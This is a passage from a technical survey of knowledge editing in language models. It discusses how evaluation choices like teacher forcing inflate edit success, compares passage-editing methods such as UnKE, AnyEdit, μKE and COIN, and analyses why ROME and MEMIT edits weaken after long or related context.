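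For example, an edit might change the answer "Rosario, Argentina" to "Milan, Italy", with each word counted as one token. An unedited model that writes freely gives the old answer and gets neither token right. Under teacher forcing, it still gets the first token wrong, but the program puts "Milan" into the text anyway, and the model may well predict "Italy" next. If it does, it scores 50% without having been edited.

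Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, show how large this effect can be. They gave 2,000 zsRE questions to an unedited Llama 3 8B and used another model to judge which ones it could answer. Under teacher forcing, 37.6% of the tokens still counted as correct on the questions it could not answer, compared with 40.6% on those it could. One reason is that many names are easy to complete. After "Massachusetts", the words "Institute of Technology" are likely whatever the question was.

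The other practice is to cut the output off at the length of the expected answer. Teacher forcing does this automatically, and some tests also do it when the model writes freely. If an edited model writes "Milan, Italy, not far from the Rosario club where he first played", the score covers only the first two words. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) notes that most editing datasets have expected answers of fewer than five tokens. If the answer is a single token, teacher forcing makes no difference because there are no earlier answer tokens to correct, but the cut-off still excludes the rest of the output from the score.

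The choice of scoring can also change which method looks best. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) compared several ways of scoring the same edited models. On CounterFact, MEMIT ranked first when the model only had to choose between given answers, but last on the two other measures. On zsRE, MEMIT's score on GPT-J was 72.7% when based on the model's top predictions and 62.9% when based on 20 tokens of generated text. The unedited model's score fell further, from 27.8% to 6.6%, so the stricter scoring lowered MEMIT's score but made the improvement from editing look larger.

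### *The Mirage of Model Editing*

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed study of this problem in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They built QAEdit, a dataset of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. For each model, they kept only the questions it got wrong. Each edit installed the right answer in a fresh copy of the original model.

The comparison covered six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. Four were ROME, MEMIT, MEND and GRACE. The other two were FT-M, which fine-tunes a single layer on the new answer, and WISE, which keeps edited knowledge in a side memory and routes queries to it.

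The usual scoring method gives the model only the question, applies teacher forcing, stops at the expected length, and counts matching tokens. The more realistic method puts a short instruction before the question and lets the model write freely until it produces a full stop, a line break or an end marker. GPT-4o-mini then judges whether the whole output is right.

With realistic scoring, the six methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, while the usual scoring gives about 96%. The new dataset explains little of this gap, because the average across all three models also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. GRACE scored only 1.2%, which lowers the 38.5% average. The other five methods averaged 46%, and the best, FT-M, reached 61.1%.

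Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the scoring at a time, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 of the questions. (MEND does not run on that model.) Arranged in sequence, so that each row keeps the changes above it, the results are:

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
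| Free generation instead of teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Judge instead of matching tokens | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| No cut-off at the expected length | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

Switching from teacher forcing to free generation lowered scores by 19 points on average. Without the instruction, the same switch lowered them by only 4 points, and FT-M's score did not drop. The smaller drop makes sense because a mistake has to occur before it can affect later words. When the test repeats the exact question used for the edit, the model nearly always starts correctly, so its own text matches the text teacher forcing would have supplied.

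Removing the cut-off lowered scores by another 20 points on average with the instruction, and by 61 points without it. FT-M, for instance, fell from 100% to 20.2% when the model saw only the question. In these cases, the edited model had usually given the right answer and then gone wrong. When asked about the end of April Fools' Day, one model correctly began with "April 1st" but then claimed that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Another gave the expected name, Mary Kom, in reply to a question about India's parliament, but used it to begin a sentence about Olympic boxing. A third repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over.

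These figures don't measure how often the model reverts to the original answer. The judge's instructions count a repeated answer as wrong, so a model that gives the right name three times fails. Yang and colleagues don't report how many failures were repetitions, how many were contradictions, or how often the original answer came back. They also don't measure how often an unedited model rambles after a correct answer. The loss was much smaller with the instruction, which helps the model to stop, so a good part of the loss probably comes from not stopping rather than from losing the new fact.

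Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results of GRACE and WISE mainly to errors that follow a correct answer. Their breakdown supports this for WISE, but for GRACE only when the model sees the bare question. With the instruction, GRACE scored just 0.3% even before they removed the cut-off. Adding a few words before the question lowered even its teacher-forced score to 41.2%, so most of its edits failed at the start of the answer.

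Jung, Son and Lim (2026) found a similar gap in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, after making several hundred zsRE edits in sequence with AlphaEdit on Llama 3.1 8B. The edited model scored 88.2% with teacher forcing and 53.8% with free generation. The gap did not appear on reworded questions from another dataset, MQuAKE, where the same method scored slightly higher with free generation (51.4%) than with teacher forcing (49.7%).

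### How small error rates add up

All of these tests involve one short answer, whereas an article may depend on the edited fact many times. Suppose an article about the Eiffel Tower touches on its location at ten points, and each has a probability of 0.95 of agreeing with the edit. If the ten points are independent, the probability that all of them agree is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

so about four articles in ten would contain at least one error. With twenty such points, only 36% of articles would be free of errors.

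Independence here means that an error at one point doesn't change the chance of an error at another. Real errors probably cluster, because once "Paris" or "Rome" is in the text, the model is more likely to write it again. Some edits are also weaker than others and will tend to fail at many points in the same article. The LEME ratings are consistent with clustering, since nearly all of the articles scored at one end of the scale or the other.

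When errors cluster in the same articles, the estimate of 60% is too pessimistic. In the extreme case, 95% of articles would be right throughout and 5% wrong throughout, and the error rate at each point would still be 5%. If the errors were instead spread so that no article had more than one, only half of the articles would be fully consistent. So with a success rate of 95% at each point, anywhere from 50% to 95% of articles could be free of errors.

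Teacher forcing is especially misleading for long texts, as a variation on the example shows. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of an error at each point until its first error, and then places the tower in Paris at every later point. Again, 60% of articles are right throughout, but the share of all points that agree with the edit is now 76%, and at the tenth point it is 60%. A teacher-forced test would still report 95%, because it would replace the wrong word with the right one after each error.

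### Training on the model's own answers

If edits fail because researchers optimise them on correct earlier text, one remedy is to train the model on text it writes itself. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a second training stage called consolidation.

The first stage installs the fact. The unedited model receives the question with its new answer and writes step-by-step reasoning that leads to it. Li and colleagues discard reasoning that clearly doesn't fit the answer, then fine-tune the model on the rest. To limit side effects, they change only the feed-forward weights in five layers and restrict how far each token's probability can rise. For each token a, they compare its current probability with its probability before the edit:

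$$r = \frac{p_{\text{current}}(a \mid \text{question and earlier tokens})}{p_{\text{before}}(a \mid \text{question and earlier tokens})}$$

Once r exceeds 1.6, training stops raising that token's probability. This stage still uses teacher forcing, because the earlier tokens come from the prepared text.

For consolidation, Li and colleagues use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight complete answers to each question, and a program scores each one. A correct final answer adds 0.7 points, no superfluous text adds 0.15, reasoning that agrees with the answer adds 0.1, and the right format adds 0.05. Training makes answers that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. Because the score depends on the whole answer, one that states the new fact and keeps to it scores higher than one that states it and later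 retracts it.

Li and colleagues tested this after 1,000 edits in sequence, asking the model to reason step by step and having GPT-4.1 judge the full output. These are the results on zsRE for Llama 3 8B:

| Edit | Without consolidation | With consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| FT-M | 16.6% | 62.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7% | 50.4% |

EtCon's own two stages together scored 73.5%, and 63.1% on reworded questions. The scores without consolidation are low partly because a thousand successive edits damage one another, so they are not directly comparable with the scores for single edits in *The Mirage of Model Editing*.

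Li and colleagues conclude that EtCon's first stage stores the fact and that consolidation gets the model to use it, because consolidation does little for an unedited model. But the first stage may do little more than make the new answer turn up occasionally, and the rewards during consolidation may then teach the model the fact itself. On CounterFact, the first stage alone produced the new answer only 3.3% of the time, while the full procedure reached 67.1%. Consolidation uses reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes writes. An unedited model almost never writes the new answer, so consolidation would do little for it under either explanation.

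The gains came with a drop in accuracy on unrelated zsRE questions, from 38.6% before editing to 30.2% after EtCon. Fifteen steps of consolidation took about an hour, and the full procedure has a hundred, so it loses much of the speed that makes editing attractive. The tests also check only one answer at the end of the reasoning, so they don't show whether consolidation would keep a fact consistent at ten points in an article.

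Li and colleagues describe a failure that closely resembles the Messi example. They trained a version without the reward for consistent reasoning, and its success rate on CounterFact fell from 67.1% to 51.6%. One edit was meant to change the citizenship of the Portuguese football coach Fernando Santos to the United States. The model's reasoning included his birth in Portugal and his time in charge of the national team, and ended with the conclusion that he was Portuguese. Its final answer was "United States of America", immediately followed by a correction that he was a citizen of Portugal. A score based only on the first words of the final answer would count this edit as a success.

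Consolidation also can't recover abilities that a model lost during editing, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from QAEdit, Qwen2.5 7B answered none of the edited questions correctly. Its score on C-Eval, a general multiple-choice exam, fell from 79.5% to 23.0%, about what guessing among four options would give. Consolidation left both results unchanged. Reinforcement learning can't help if the model no longer writes any correct answers to reinforce.

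## Facts taught from a long passage, and why the later ones are recalled worse

New information usually comes as text, such as a news report or a revised encyclopedia entry, rather than as a single changed answer. A passage edit teaches a model a whole paragraph or document at once. Facts within the same edit can therefore be far apart, with some in the first sentence and others a hundred words later.

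Most of this research uses two datasets. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) built the first, UnKEBench, for *Everything Is Editable*. It contains 1,000 paragraphs of invented facts. One describes Maurice Le Boucher as an organist who has played for over 20 years and works at St. Mary's Church. For each paragraph, ChatGPT wrote a main question, a rephrased version of it, and several sub-questions about single facts, with answers of at most 15 tokens. The second dataset, AKEW ("Assessing Knowledge Editing in the Wild"), puts edits from older datasets into paragraphs, 975 based on CounterFact and 354 based on MQuAKE. A typical one is a short biography of the Polish activist Marek Edelman in which he works in London.

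These passages are short by most standards. The Edelman paragraph has 85 words, and *AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the longest AKEW text has 156 tokens.

### Why a method built for one fact struggles with a paragraph

To find the value they store, ROME and MEMIT look for the change δ to one hidden state h (the model's internal representation at one token and one layer) that makes the target text Y most likely after the prompt X:

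$$\delta = \arg\min_{\hat\delta}\; -\log P_{h+\hat\delta}(Y \mid X)$$

When the target of an edit is a paragraph, a single change has to make the model produce every sentence in order, whereas a target like "Rome" requires changing only one prediction. Jiang and colleagues found that disturbing the prompt shifted the probability of long targets less than that of short ones. In their tests, the scores of MEMIT and AlphaEdit dropped sharply once the target exceeded about 30 tokens.

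Another difficulty is choosing where to make the change. These methods normally make it at the last token of the subject's name, but a paragraph may mention several people and places. The choice affects accuracy even for single facts. When Deng and colleagues moved the change to the last token of the question, ROME's accuracy on a test of ordinary edits fell from 77.9% to 44.1%, and MEMIT's from 74.8% to 37.6%.

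### Three methods for whole passages

Deng and colleagues' own method, UnKE, still changes one hidden state, but it gives the model more freedom to produce that state. It first finds a state h* at the last token of the question, in the seventh layer, that makes the layers above write the whole passage. It then trains all the weights of the seventh layer, including the attention weights that ROME leaves alone. If f(·) is the layer's output at a given token, training minimises

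$$\|f(q_n)-h^*\|^2+\sum_{j<n}\|f(q_j)-h_j\|^2+\sum_{t}\|f(t)-h_t\|^2$$

The first term installs the new state at the question's last token, q_n. The second keeps the layer's output unchanged at the question's earlier tokens, and the third keeps it unchanged on a sample of ordinary text. Removing only the second term ruined the edits.

AnyEdit uses several changes instead of one. It splits the passage into chunks Y₁, …, Y_N, either of a fixed length or at sentence boundaries. For each chunk, it changes the hidden state at the token just before the chunk begins:

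$$\delta_k = \arg\min_{\hat\delta}\; -\log P_{h_k+\hat\delta}(Y_k \mid X, Y_1, \dots, Y_{k-1})$$

With one chunk per sentence, AnyEdit makes the first change for the Edelman paragraph at the end of the question, so that the model produces the sentence about London. It makes the second at the end of that sentence, so that the model produces the next one, about the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising. A single update then writes all the changes into the weights. Each change is easier to compute because it covers only one sentence, but AnyEdit computes the later ones with the correct earlier sentences already in place.

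AnyEdit judges each change only by the chunk that follows it, although the change also influences all the text after that. Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *μKE*, include this influence in the objective. (The name stands for Matryoshka Unstructured Knowledge Editing, after the nested Russian dolls.) For chunk i, their method scores the change on the next chunk, then on the next two chunks together, and so on to the end:

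$$L(\delta_i) = -\frac{1}{N-i+1}\sum_{j=i}^{N}\lambda_{i,j}\,\log P_{h_i+\delta_i}(Y_i,\dots,Y_j \mid X, Y_1,\dots,Y_{i-1})$$

Changes already made for earlier chunks stay in place. In a passage with three chunks and every weight λ equal to 1, the objective for the first change counts the first chunk three times, the second twice and the third once. This order makes sense because later changes can still improve the later chunks but not the first. In practice, the method gives more weight to stretches of text that pull the change in a different direction from the first chunk, because the first chunk would otherwise dominate.

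These are ROUGE-L scores for Llama 3 8B, mostly from Su and colleagues, who reran AnyEdit. ROUGE-L measures how closely the model's answer matches the wording of the passage. The last two rows combine the chunked methods with UnKE's method of training a whole layer.

| Method | UnKEBench, main question | UnKEBench, rephrased | AKEW (CounterFact), main question | AKEW (CounterFact), rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
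| Unedited | 23.7 | 23.5 | 15.7 | 5.5 |
| MEMIT | 30.5 | 28.7 | 32.2 | 16.1 |
| UnKE | 93.3 | 78.4 | 96.4 | 32.9 |
| AnyEdit | 90.4 | 80.5 | 95.5 | 46.3 |
| µKE | 91.8 | 77.6 | 93.8 | 37.4 |
| AnyEdit, whole layer | 99.6 | 77.5 | 100.0 | 42.7 |
| µKE, whole layer | 99.8 | 80.1 | 100.0 | 40.9 |

Models edited with any of the three methods reproduce the passage far better than models edited with MEMIT. The differences between the three are less certain. Jiang and colleagues report 95.6 for AnyEdit on the rephrased UnKEBench questions, which is higher than the score they report on the main questions and 15 points above Su and colleagues' rerun. µKE's advantage also depends on the measure and the model. On UnKEBench, it raised BLEU, which counts matching short sequences of words, from 77.9 to 90.2, while ROUGE-L barely changed. On AKEW, µKE had lower ROUGE-L scores than AnyEdit with Llama 3 but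 higher scores on the main questions with Qwen2.5 7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba.

### Reciting a passage and answering questions about it

The main question about Le Boucher is what his profession is and why people seek him out, and the expected answer is the entire paragraph. A model with a high score has learned to recite the passage when given the question. Users are more likely to ask how long he has played the organ, which requires the model to pick out one fact.

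ROUGE-L mostly measures recitation. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the output and in the reference text, allowing for gaps, and compares its length with theirs:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{length of shared series}}{\text{length of reference}},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{length of shared series}}{\text{length of output}}$$

The usual score, F1, combines the two. The Edelman paragraph mentions London three times. A model that recited the paragraph perfectly except for writing "Paris" each time would match 82 of the 85 words and score about 96%, despite getting the edited fact wrong. The correct answer "London" on its own would score close to zero.

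The other common measure, which these studies call BERTScore, compares numerical representations of the texts' meaning. Being on the right topic raises a text's score, so even the unedited Llama 3 scores 63 on UnKEBench, and one wrong city in a paragraph hardly changes the score.

Deng and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b-chat could closely match a passage's wording and still get most of the sub-questions wrong. After an UnKE edit, its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with the passage's wording, was 98.7%, but its accuracy on the sub-questions was only 42.5%. With the passage in the prompt instead, ROUGE-L was 39.4% and accuracy was 94.6%. They compare the in-context method to cheating, since the model only has to read the answer.

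Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, tested only the second ability. They compared UnKE and AnyEdit with plain fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict each word of the passage from the words before it and needs no main question. They also turned the tested facts into triples and installed them separately with AlphaEdit. The table gives ROUGE-L recall for Llama 3 8B. ROUGE-L is fairer here because the reference is a short answer to a specific question.

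| Method | AKEW, completing a sentence | AKEW, answering a question | UnKEBench, answering a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 16.4 | 42.5 | 22.9 |
| UnKE | 20.4 | 42.2 | 24.0 |
| AnyEdit | 18.7 | 42.3 | 19.7 |
| AlphaEdit on separate facts | 35.8 | 54.2 | 39.7 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 51.6 | 59.1 | 41.6 |
| Fine-tuning (one layer) | 58.1 | 60.9 | 57.3 |

(LoRA trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. The unedited model does fairly well on AKEW questions, probably because many of the surrounding facts are true and some answers repeat words from the question.)

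UnKE and AnyEdit reproduced more than 90% of the UnKEBench passages, yet here they scored about the same as an unedited model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these methods tie the passage to the exact question used for the edit. UnKE may transfer better than the table implies, since Deng and colleagues reported 42.5% for it, compared with only about 25% for ROME and MEMIT on the same test. The two studies used different models and scores, and both teams were promoting their own methods. But both found that a model's ability to recite a passage doesn't reliably show that it can answer questions about it.

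### Recall falls with position in the passage

Fine-tuning did much better, but not equally for all facts. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the AKEW paragraphs based on CounterFact, then sorted the test questions by where each answer appears in the paragraph. Scores fell steadily from the first fact to those in seventh place or later, by up to 56.0% in ROUGE and 38.3% in BERTScore. Both models showed this decline with three kinds of fine-tuning, both when completing sentences and when answering questions. UnKEBench gave a similar but smoother curve, perhaps because a language model sorted its questions and made some mistakes.

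One AKEW paragraph describes the French actress Blanchette Brunoy. Its second sentence says she began her acting career in the 1930s. After fine-tuning on the paragraph, Llama 3 completed "Brunoy began her acting career in" with "the 1990s".

Zhou and colleagues call their explanation context reliance. Fine-tuning on a text x₁, …, x_T minimises

$$L_{\text{train}}=\frac{-\log P(x_2\mid x_1)-\log P(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)-\dots-\log P(x_T\mid x_1,\dots,x_{T-1})}{T-1}$$

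so the model learns each word as a continuation of everything before it. When it learns "1930s", it has just read that Brunoy was known for film and theatre, spoke Russian and was born in 1915. It may link "1930s" to this whole combination instead of to Brunoy's name and career. A direct question leaves most of the combination out. The later a fact appears, the more text preceded it in training and the more is missing from the question.

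To test this, Zhou and colleagues put the text that preceded each fact in front of its question, after checking that this text didn't contain the answer. The probability of the right answer had been much lower for late facts, but it almost recovered when the text was added. So the model had stored at least some of the facts it had failed to give.

An edited model may fail to recall a fact from late in the training passage when given a short prompt, but recall it after a hundred words of that passage. The usual concern about persistence is the opposite, that an edit works in a short prompt and fails in a longer one. A retention rate would leave out a fact that fails in the short prompt, because it is measured only on edits that succeed there. The model could also state a late fact correctly while reciting the passage, then get it wrong when asked directly.

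Some fine-tuned models seem to supply the missing context themselves. One UnKEBench paragraph gives the birth date of the biologist Kalevi Kull and then mentions a birth certificate from the Florentia City Hall. When asked for the date, the fine-tuned model began with the birth certificate, kept repeating that phrase, and never gave the date.

### What one training step can do

Zhou and colleagues also prove that context reliance can arise in a simplified model with one layer, one training example and one training step. The model attends to only two earlier words, one relevant to the fact (say, "Brunoy") and one from the incidental context. The training step strengthens the link from both words to the new answer.

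For example, suppose that the model attends equally to the two words. The relevant word already supports an old answer with a strength of 0.71, and the training step has size 0.8. By the theorem's formulas, the scores are then:

| Words present in the prompt | New answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant word and context word | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Relevant word only | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The model gives the new answer when both words are present because their support for it adds up. Without the context word, the new answer loses part of that support and the old answer no longer competes with anything for the model's attention, so the model reverts to the old answer.

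Zhou and colleagues describe context reliance as an inherent consequence of this kind of training, but the theorem supports a weaker claim. In the example, it applies only to step sizes between 0.5 and 1. A larger step would make the new answer win in both rows. The theorem also has a single context word, so it doesn't predict that reliance will grow with the length of the preceding text. The experiments are better evidence that more training doesn't fix the problem, since the decline remained when Zhou and colleagues varied training from 10 to 30 steps. The decline was also steeper in larger models, across four sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

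### Training the model to ignore distant text

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, COIN (context-independent editing), adds a penalty for relying on distant words. At each point in the passage, the model predicts the next word twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only the last k tokens. The penalty is the average difference between the two predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

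$$L_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t)\big)$$

COIN minimises this together with the ordinary training loss and a third term that discourages changes to unrelated knowledge:

$$L_{\text{COIN}} = L_{\text{train}} + \alpha L_{\text{align}} + \beta L_{\text{cons}}$$

With ordinary fine-tuning, ROUGE fell by 41.8% from the first facts to the last, and BERTScore fell by 30.5%. With COIN, the drops were 22.9% and 19.1%. In the Kull example, the model trained with COIN gave the date of birth without mentioning the certificate.

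COIN also raised the average scores. The headline gain of 23.6% is the relative improvement in F1 on UnKEBench for one model, the chat version of Llama 3, where F1 rose from 36.0 to 44.5. (The paper's introduction gives 25.6%, which is the gain in precision.) Recall, which better shows whether the answer appeared at all, rose by 12.7%, from 57.3 to 64.6, so part of the F1 gain comes from shorter answers with less irrelevant text. On the version of Llama 3 without chat training, F1 rose by only 3.8%.

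When Zhou and colleagues tested the two added terms separately on UnKEBench, the context penalty alone raised recall to 63.6, close to the full method's score. The term that protects unrelated knowledge raised recall only to 58.8 but improved precision more. This supports their view that reducing reliance on context is what makes more facts available.

The penalty may cause errors about other people. For chat models, k is only 5. In "Brunoy began her acting career in the 1930s", the five words before the date are "her acting career in the", which don't include Brunoy's name. The penalty therefore pushes the model towards "1930s" after those words, whichever actress the text is about. Zhou and colleagues checked for side effects with GLUE, a set of general language tests, which would not reveal new errors about other actresses. They acknowledge that some facts need a longer window than others.

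### Other reasons why late facts might be harder

Later facts may be recalled worse because they are a different kind of fact. The example paragraphs tend to open with who someone is and the fact being edited, and then become vaguer. The Edelman paragraph ends with his legacy around the world, and one answer in the Brunoy paragraph is that she gained recognition for "her talent and dedication to her craft". A model could learn that sentence well and still word its answer differently. The mix of paragraphs also changes with position, because only those with at least seven questions contribute to the last group. Zhou and colleagues report the unedited model's average score but not its score at each position, so it's unclear how much of the decline existed before training.

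Restoring the context partly addresses this problem, because it compares the same question with and without the preceding text. But the text may also hint at the answer. A description of an admired actress makes "talent and dedication" more likely even for a model that never trained on the paragraph. To rule this out, one would ask an unedited model the same question with and without the text, then subtract any improvement from the edited model's. Zhou and colleagues don't report this comparison.

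An experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that context reliance is not the whole explanation. They split each paragraph into sentences and trained on each sentence separately, so that the model could not learn to rely on earlier ones. Recall of late facts improved slightly and recall of early facts got much worse, but later facts were still recalled less well than early ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to sentences that make no sense alone, such as those that begin with "he" or "it". That is plausible, but it would give late facts another disadvantage, because their sentences often don't name the person they describe. Training on several paraphrases of each paragraph lowered scores at every position.

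COIN's results are the best evidence that context reliance contributes to the decline. If late facts were recalled worse only because they were harder or vaguer, penalizing the use of distant text should not have narrowed the gap so much. But more than half of the gap remained, so the decline may have other causes too. A more direct test would reorder the same facts so that each appears early in one version of a passage and late in another.

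### Many passages in a row

The near-perfect recitation scores for UnKE, AnyEdit and µKE come from editing one passage at a time. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*ManiEdit*, 2026) instead edited 500 UnKEBench passages into Qwen2.5 7B one after another and then asked the main questions. AnyEdit's ROUGE-L was 15.9 and UnKE's 8.1. Both are below the 25.9 that Jiang and colleagues report for the unedited model, so the edits had damaged the model's ability to answer questions. On three general language tests, AnyEdit's accuracy fell to nearly zero after the first 100 edits.

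A revised version, AnyEdit++, begins a new chunk where the text is hardest for the model to predict instead of after a fixed number of tokens. In Liu and colleagues' test, ROUGE-L rose from 13.7 to 22.3 on AKEW's CounterFact passages but fell from 15.9 to 13.2 on UnKEBench.

ManiEdit also chooses its chunk boundaries differently. It looks for tokens whose internal representation k is unusual compared with ordinary text, using the score

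$$S(k)=k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}k$$

where Σ describes how such representations normally vary. The more unusual the representation, the smaller the weight change needed to attach new text to it, and the less the change disturbs everything else. ManiEdit also steers each update away from the directions used by earlier edits. After 500 edits, its ROUGE-L on UnKEBench was 39.4, the highest of the nine methods, and its accuracy on the three language tests stayed within about two points of the original model's. Even so, 39.4 is far from the scores above 90 that AnyEdit and UnKE reach with a single passage.

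## Questions asked after a long stretch of text

When a user pastes in a long document and then asks about an edited fact, the document can change only the internal states that the edited weights act on, not the weights themselves. A short calculation shows how for ROME.

### The edit's strength depends on the key

ROME stores the new fact in one layer's weight matrix W, as a key k\* for the Eiffel Tower paired with a value v\* that leads to "Rome". The layer multiplies W by the tower's key and passes the result to the layers above. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) restate the edited matrix in *Keys to Robust Edits* as

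$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v^*-Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

where C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text, so it records how keys usually vary. Multiplying this matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*.

After a long passage, however, the tower's key is no longer k\*. The layers below the edit have already mixed information from the preceding words into it, which gives some other vector k′. The edited layer then outputs

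$$\hat Wk' = Wk' + s\,(v^*-Wk^*),\qquad s=\frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k'}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

The first term is what the unedited layer would have produced, and the second is the edit's contribution multiplied by s. If the key hasn't moved, s is 1 and the edit has its full effect. If s is 0, the edit has no effect, even though it is still in the weights.

For example, suppose keys have only two coordinates, k\* = (2, 1), and C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.5, 1), and the denominator of s is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. If the preceding text moves the key to (1, 1), the numerator is 1.5 and s is 0.75. If the text moves the key to (2, 0), the numerator is 1 and s is 0.5. The key moves the same distance in both cases, but the second shift weakens the edit twice as much.

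Whether the model still outputs "Rome" also depends on how far above "Rome" the unedited model scores "Paris". Suppose this gap is 5 points, the full edit adds 8 points to "Rome", and the later layers pass on the edit's contribution in proportion, which real networks do only roughly. At s = 0.75 the edit adds 6 points, and "Rome" wins by 1. At s = 0.5 it adds 4, and "Paris" wins by 1. A key can therefore drift a long way without any visible effect before a little more drift reverses the answer.

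Text can also raise the original answer's score in the later layers without moving the key any further. For example, a passage that describes the Seine and the Louvre may add 2 points to "Paris". Then s = 0.75 is no longer enough, and the model reverts to "Paris".

The formula has no term for distance. The edit's contribution would stay intact through ten thousand words that left the key at k\* and gave no hint of Paris, but a single sentence could undo it. Length matters only indirectly, for example if longer texts move the key further or contain more hints. A long text also gives the later layers more tokens to attend to, which could make it harder for them to pick up the edited information.

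ROME partly accounts for drift by computing k\* as the average of the subject's keys after several short random prefixes, and it optimises v\* over such prefixes too. The version that Ma and colleagues describe uses twenty prefixes, half with five tokens and half with ten. A document of several hundred words is far longer than any of these.

MEMIT solves a similar equation for many facts at once. In the form that Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) give in *EAMET*, its contribution at a shifted key works out as

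$$\Delta k'=\sum_j w_j r_j,\qquad w_j=k_j^{\top}\Big(C+\sum_i k_ik_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}k'$$

where r_j is the change that edit j should make to the layer's output. With a single edit, the effect shrinks by the same factor s as in ROME. With many edits, a shifted key can also pick up parts of the changes meant for other subjects.

### How far the key moves

Yan and colleagues measured s for CounterFact subjects on Llama 2 7B. Putting 512 tokens of random Wikipedia text before the prompt lowered s to between 0.2 and 0.9. Using another name for the subject, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", generally lowered it to below 0.4.

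Most edits still worked after the added text. ROME succeeded on all 400 test facts with a short prompt and on 89.8% after 512 tokens. MEMIT fell from 99.3% to between 92% and 94%. These edits were evidently stronger than they needed to be, like the one in the example at s = 0.75. Yan and colleagues also found that the values ROME inserts are much larger than the layer's usual outputs, which would explain how an edit can lose half its contribution and still work. ROME succeeded only about 61% of the time when the prompt used another name for the subject, a much larger drop than 512 tokens of unrelated text caused.

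The losses were larger on zsRE, where ROME fell from 92.1% to 68.2%, a retention rate of at most 74%, and MEMIT fell from 88.5% to 72.0%. On both datasets, an edit counted as successful if the new answer was the model's top prediction, so the test didn't cover what the model would have written next.

To repair drifted keys, Yan and colleagues add a small trained module, REP, that moves them back towards k\*. With ROME on CounterFact, REP raised success on alternative names from 61.0% to 88.0%, but after 512 tokens it raised success only from 89.8% to 91.7%. If drifted keys had caused the remaining failures, restoring the keys should have helped more. Those failures may therefore come from the later layers. It's also possible that the module failed to correct the keys in these cases, and a measurement of s with the module switched on would settle the question. (The paper's headline gain of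 66.4 points is for subjects whose names have their tokens in scrambled order, which few users would type.)

The edited matrix also acts on every other token in the text. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia for unrelated text whose keys resemble those of CounterFact subjects. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended with the name "Kobe". An edit about Jordan could therefore disturb the model's output about Kobe Bryant. A long document can contain more of these near-matches than a short prompt.

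### Text about the edited subject

Random text rarely hints at the original answer, but a document that a user asks about often does. Ma and colleagues tested this in 2024 on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. These models date from 2023, so the size of the losses may not carry over to current ones. The researchers made one edit at a time, used 2,000 facts from CounterFact, and put one of four kinds of text before the question:

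- related text, which is about 300 words from the subject's Wikipedia page with the original answer removed
- the same text with a passage about a random other subject in front of it
- a dialogue of three to five turns about the subject, which a language model wrote from the Wikipedia text
- the same kind of dialogue with an unrelated exchange inserted, such as a hotel booking

One edit changes the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary from Persian to Russian. The related text no longer contains the word "Persian", but it still mentions Tehran University Press, a strong hint that the dictionary is in Persian.

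An output counts as accurate if its first sentence contains the new answer, and as a reversion if it contains the original one. A few outputs contain both. The table gives the percentages for Llama 2 7B on direct questions, which use the wording of the edit, with accuracy first and reversion second:

| Text before the question | ROME | MEMIT | In-context edit (IKE) | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
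| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Related text | 55.7 / 26.3 | 81.2 / 14.5 | 93.2 / 8.2 | 70.9 / 9.8 |
| Unrelated, then related text | 51.7 / 20.8 | 79.9 / 12.0 | 98.3 / 5.0 | 42.2 / 13.9 |
| Dialogue about the subject | 56.7 / 20.0 | 81.6 / 9.7 | 93.6 / 7.4 | 69.8 / 9.5 |
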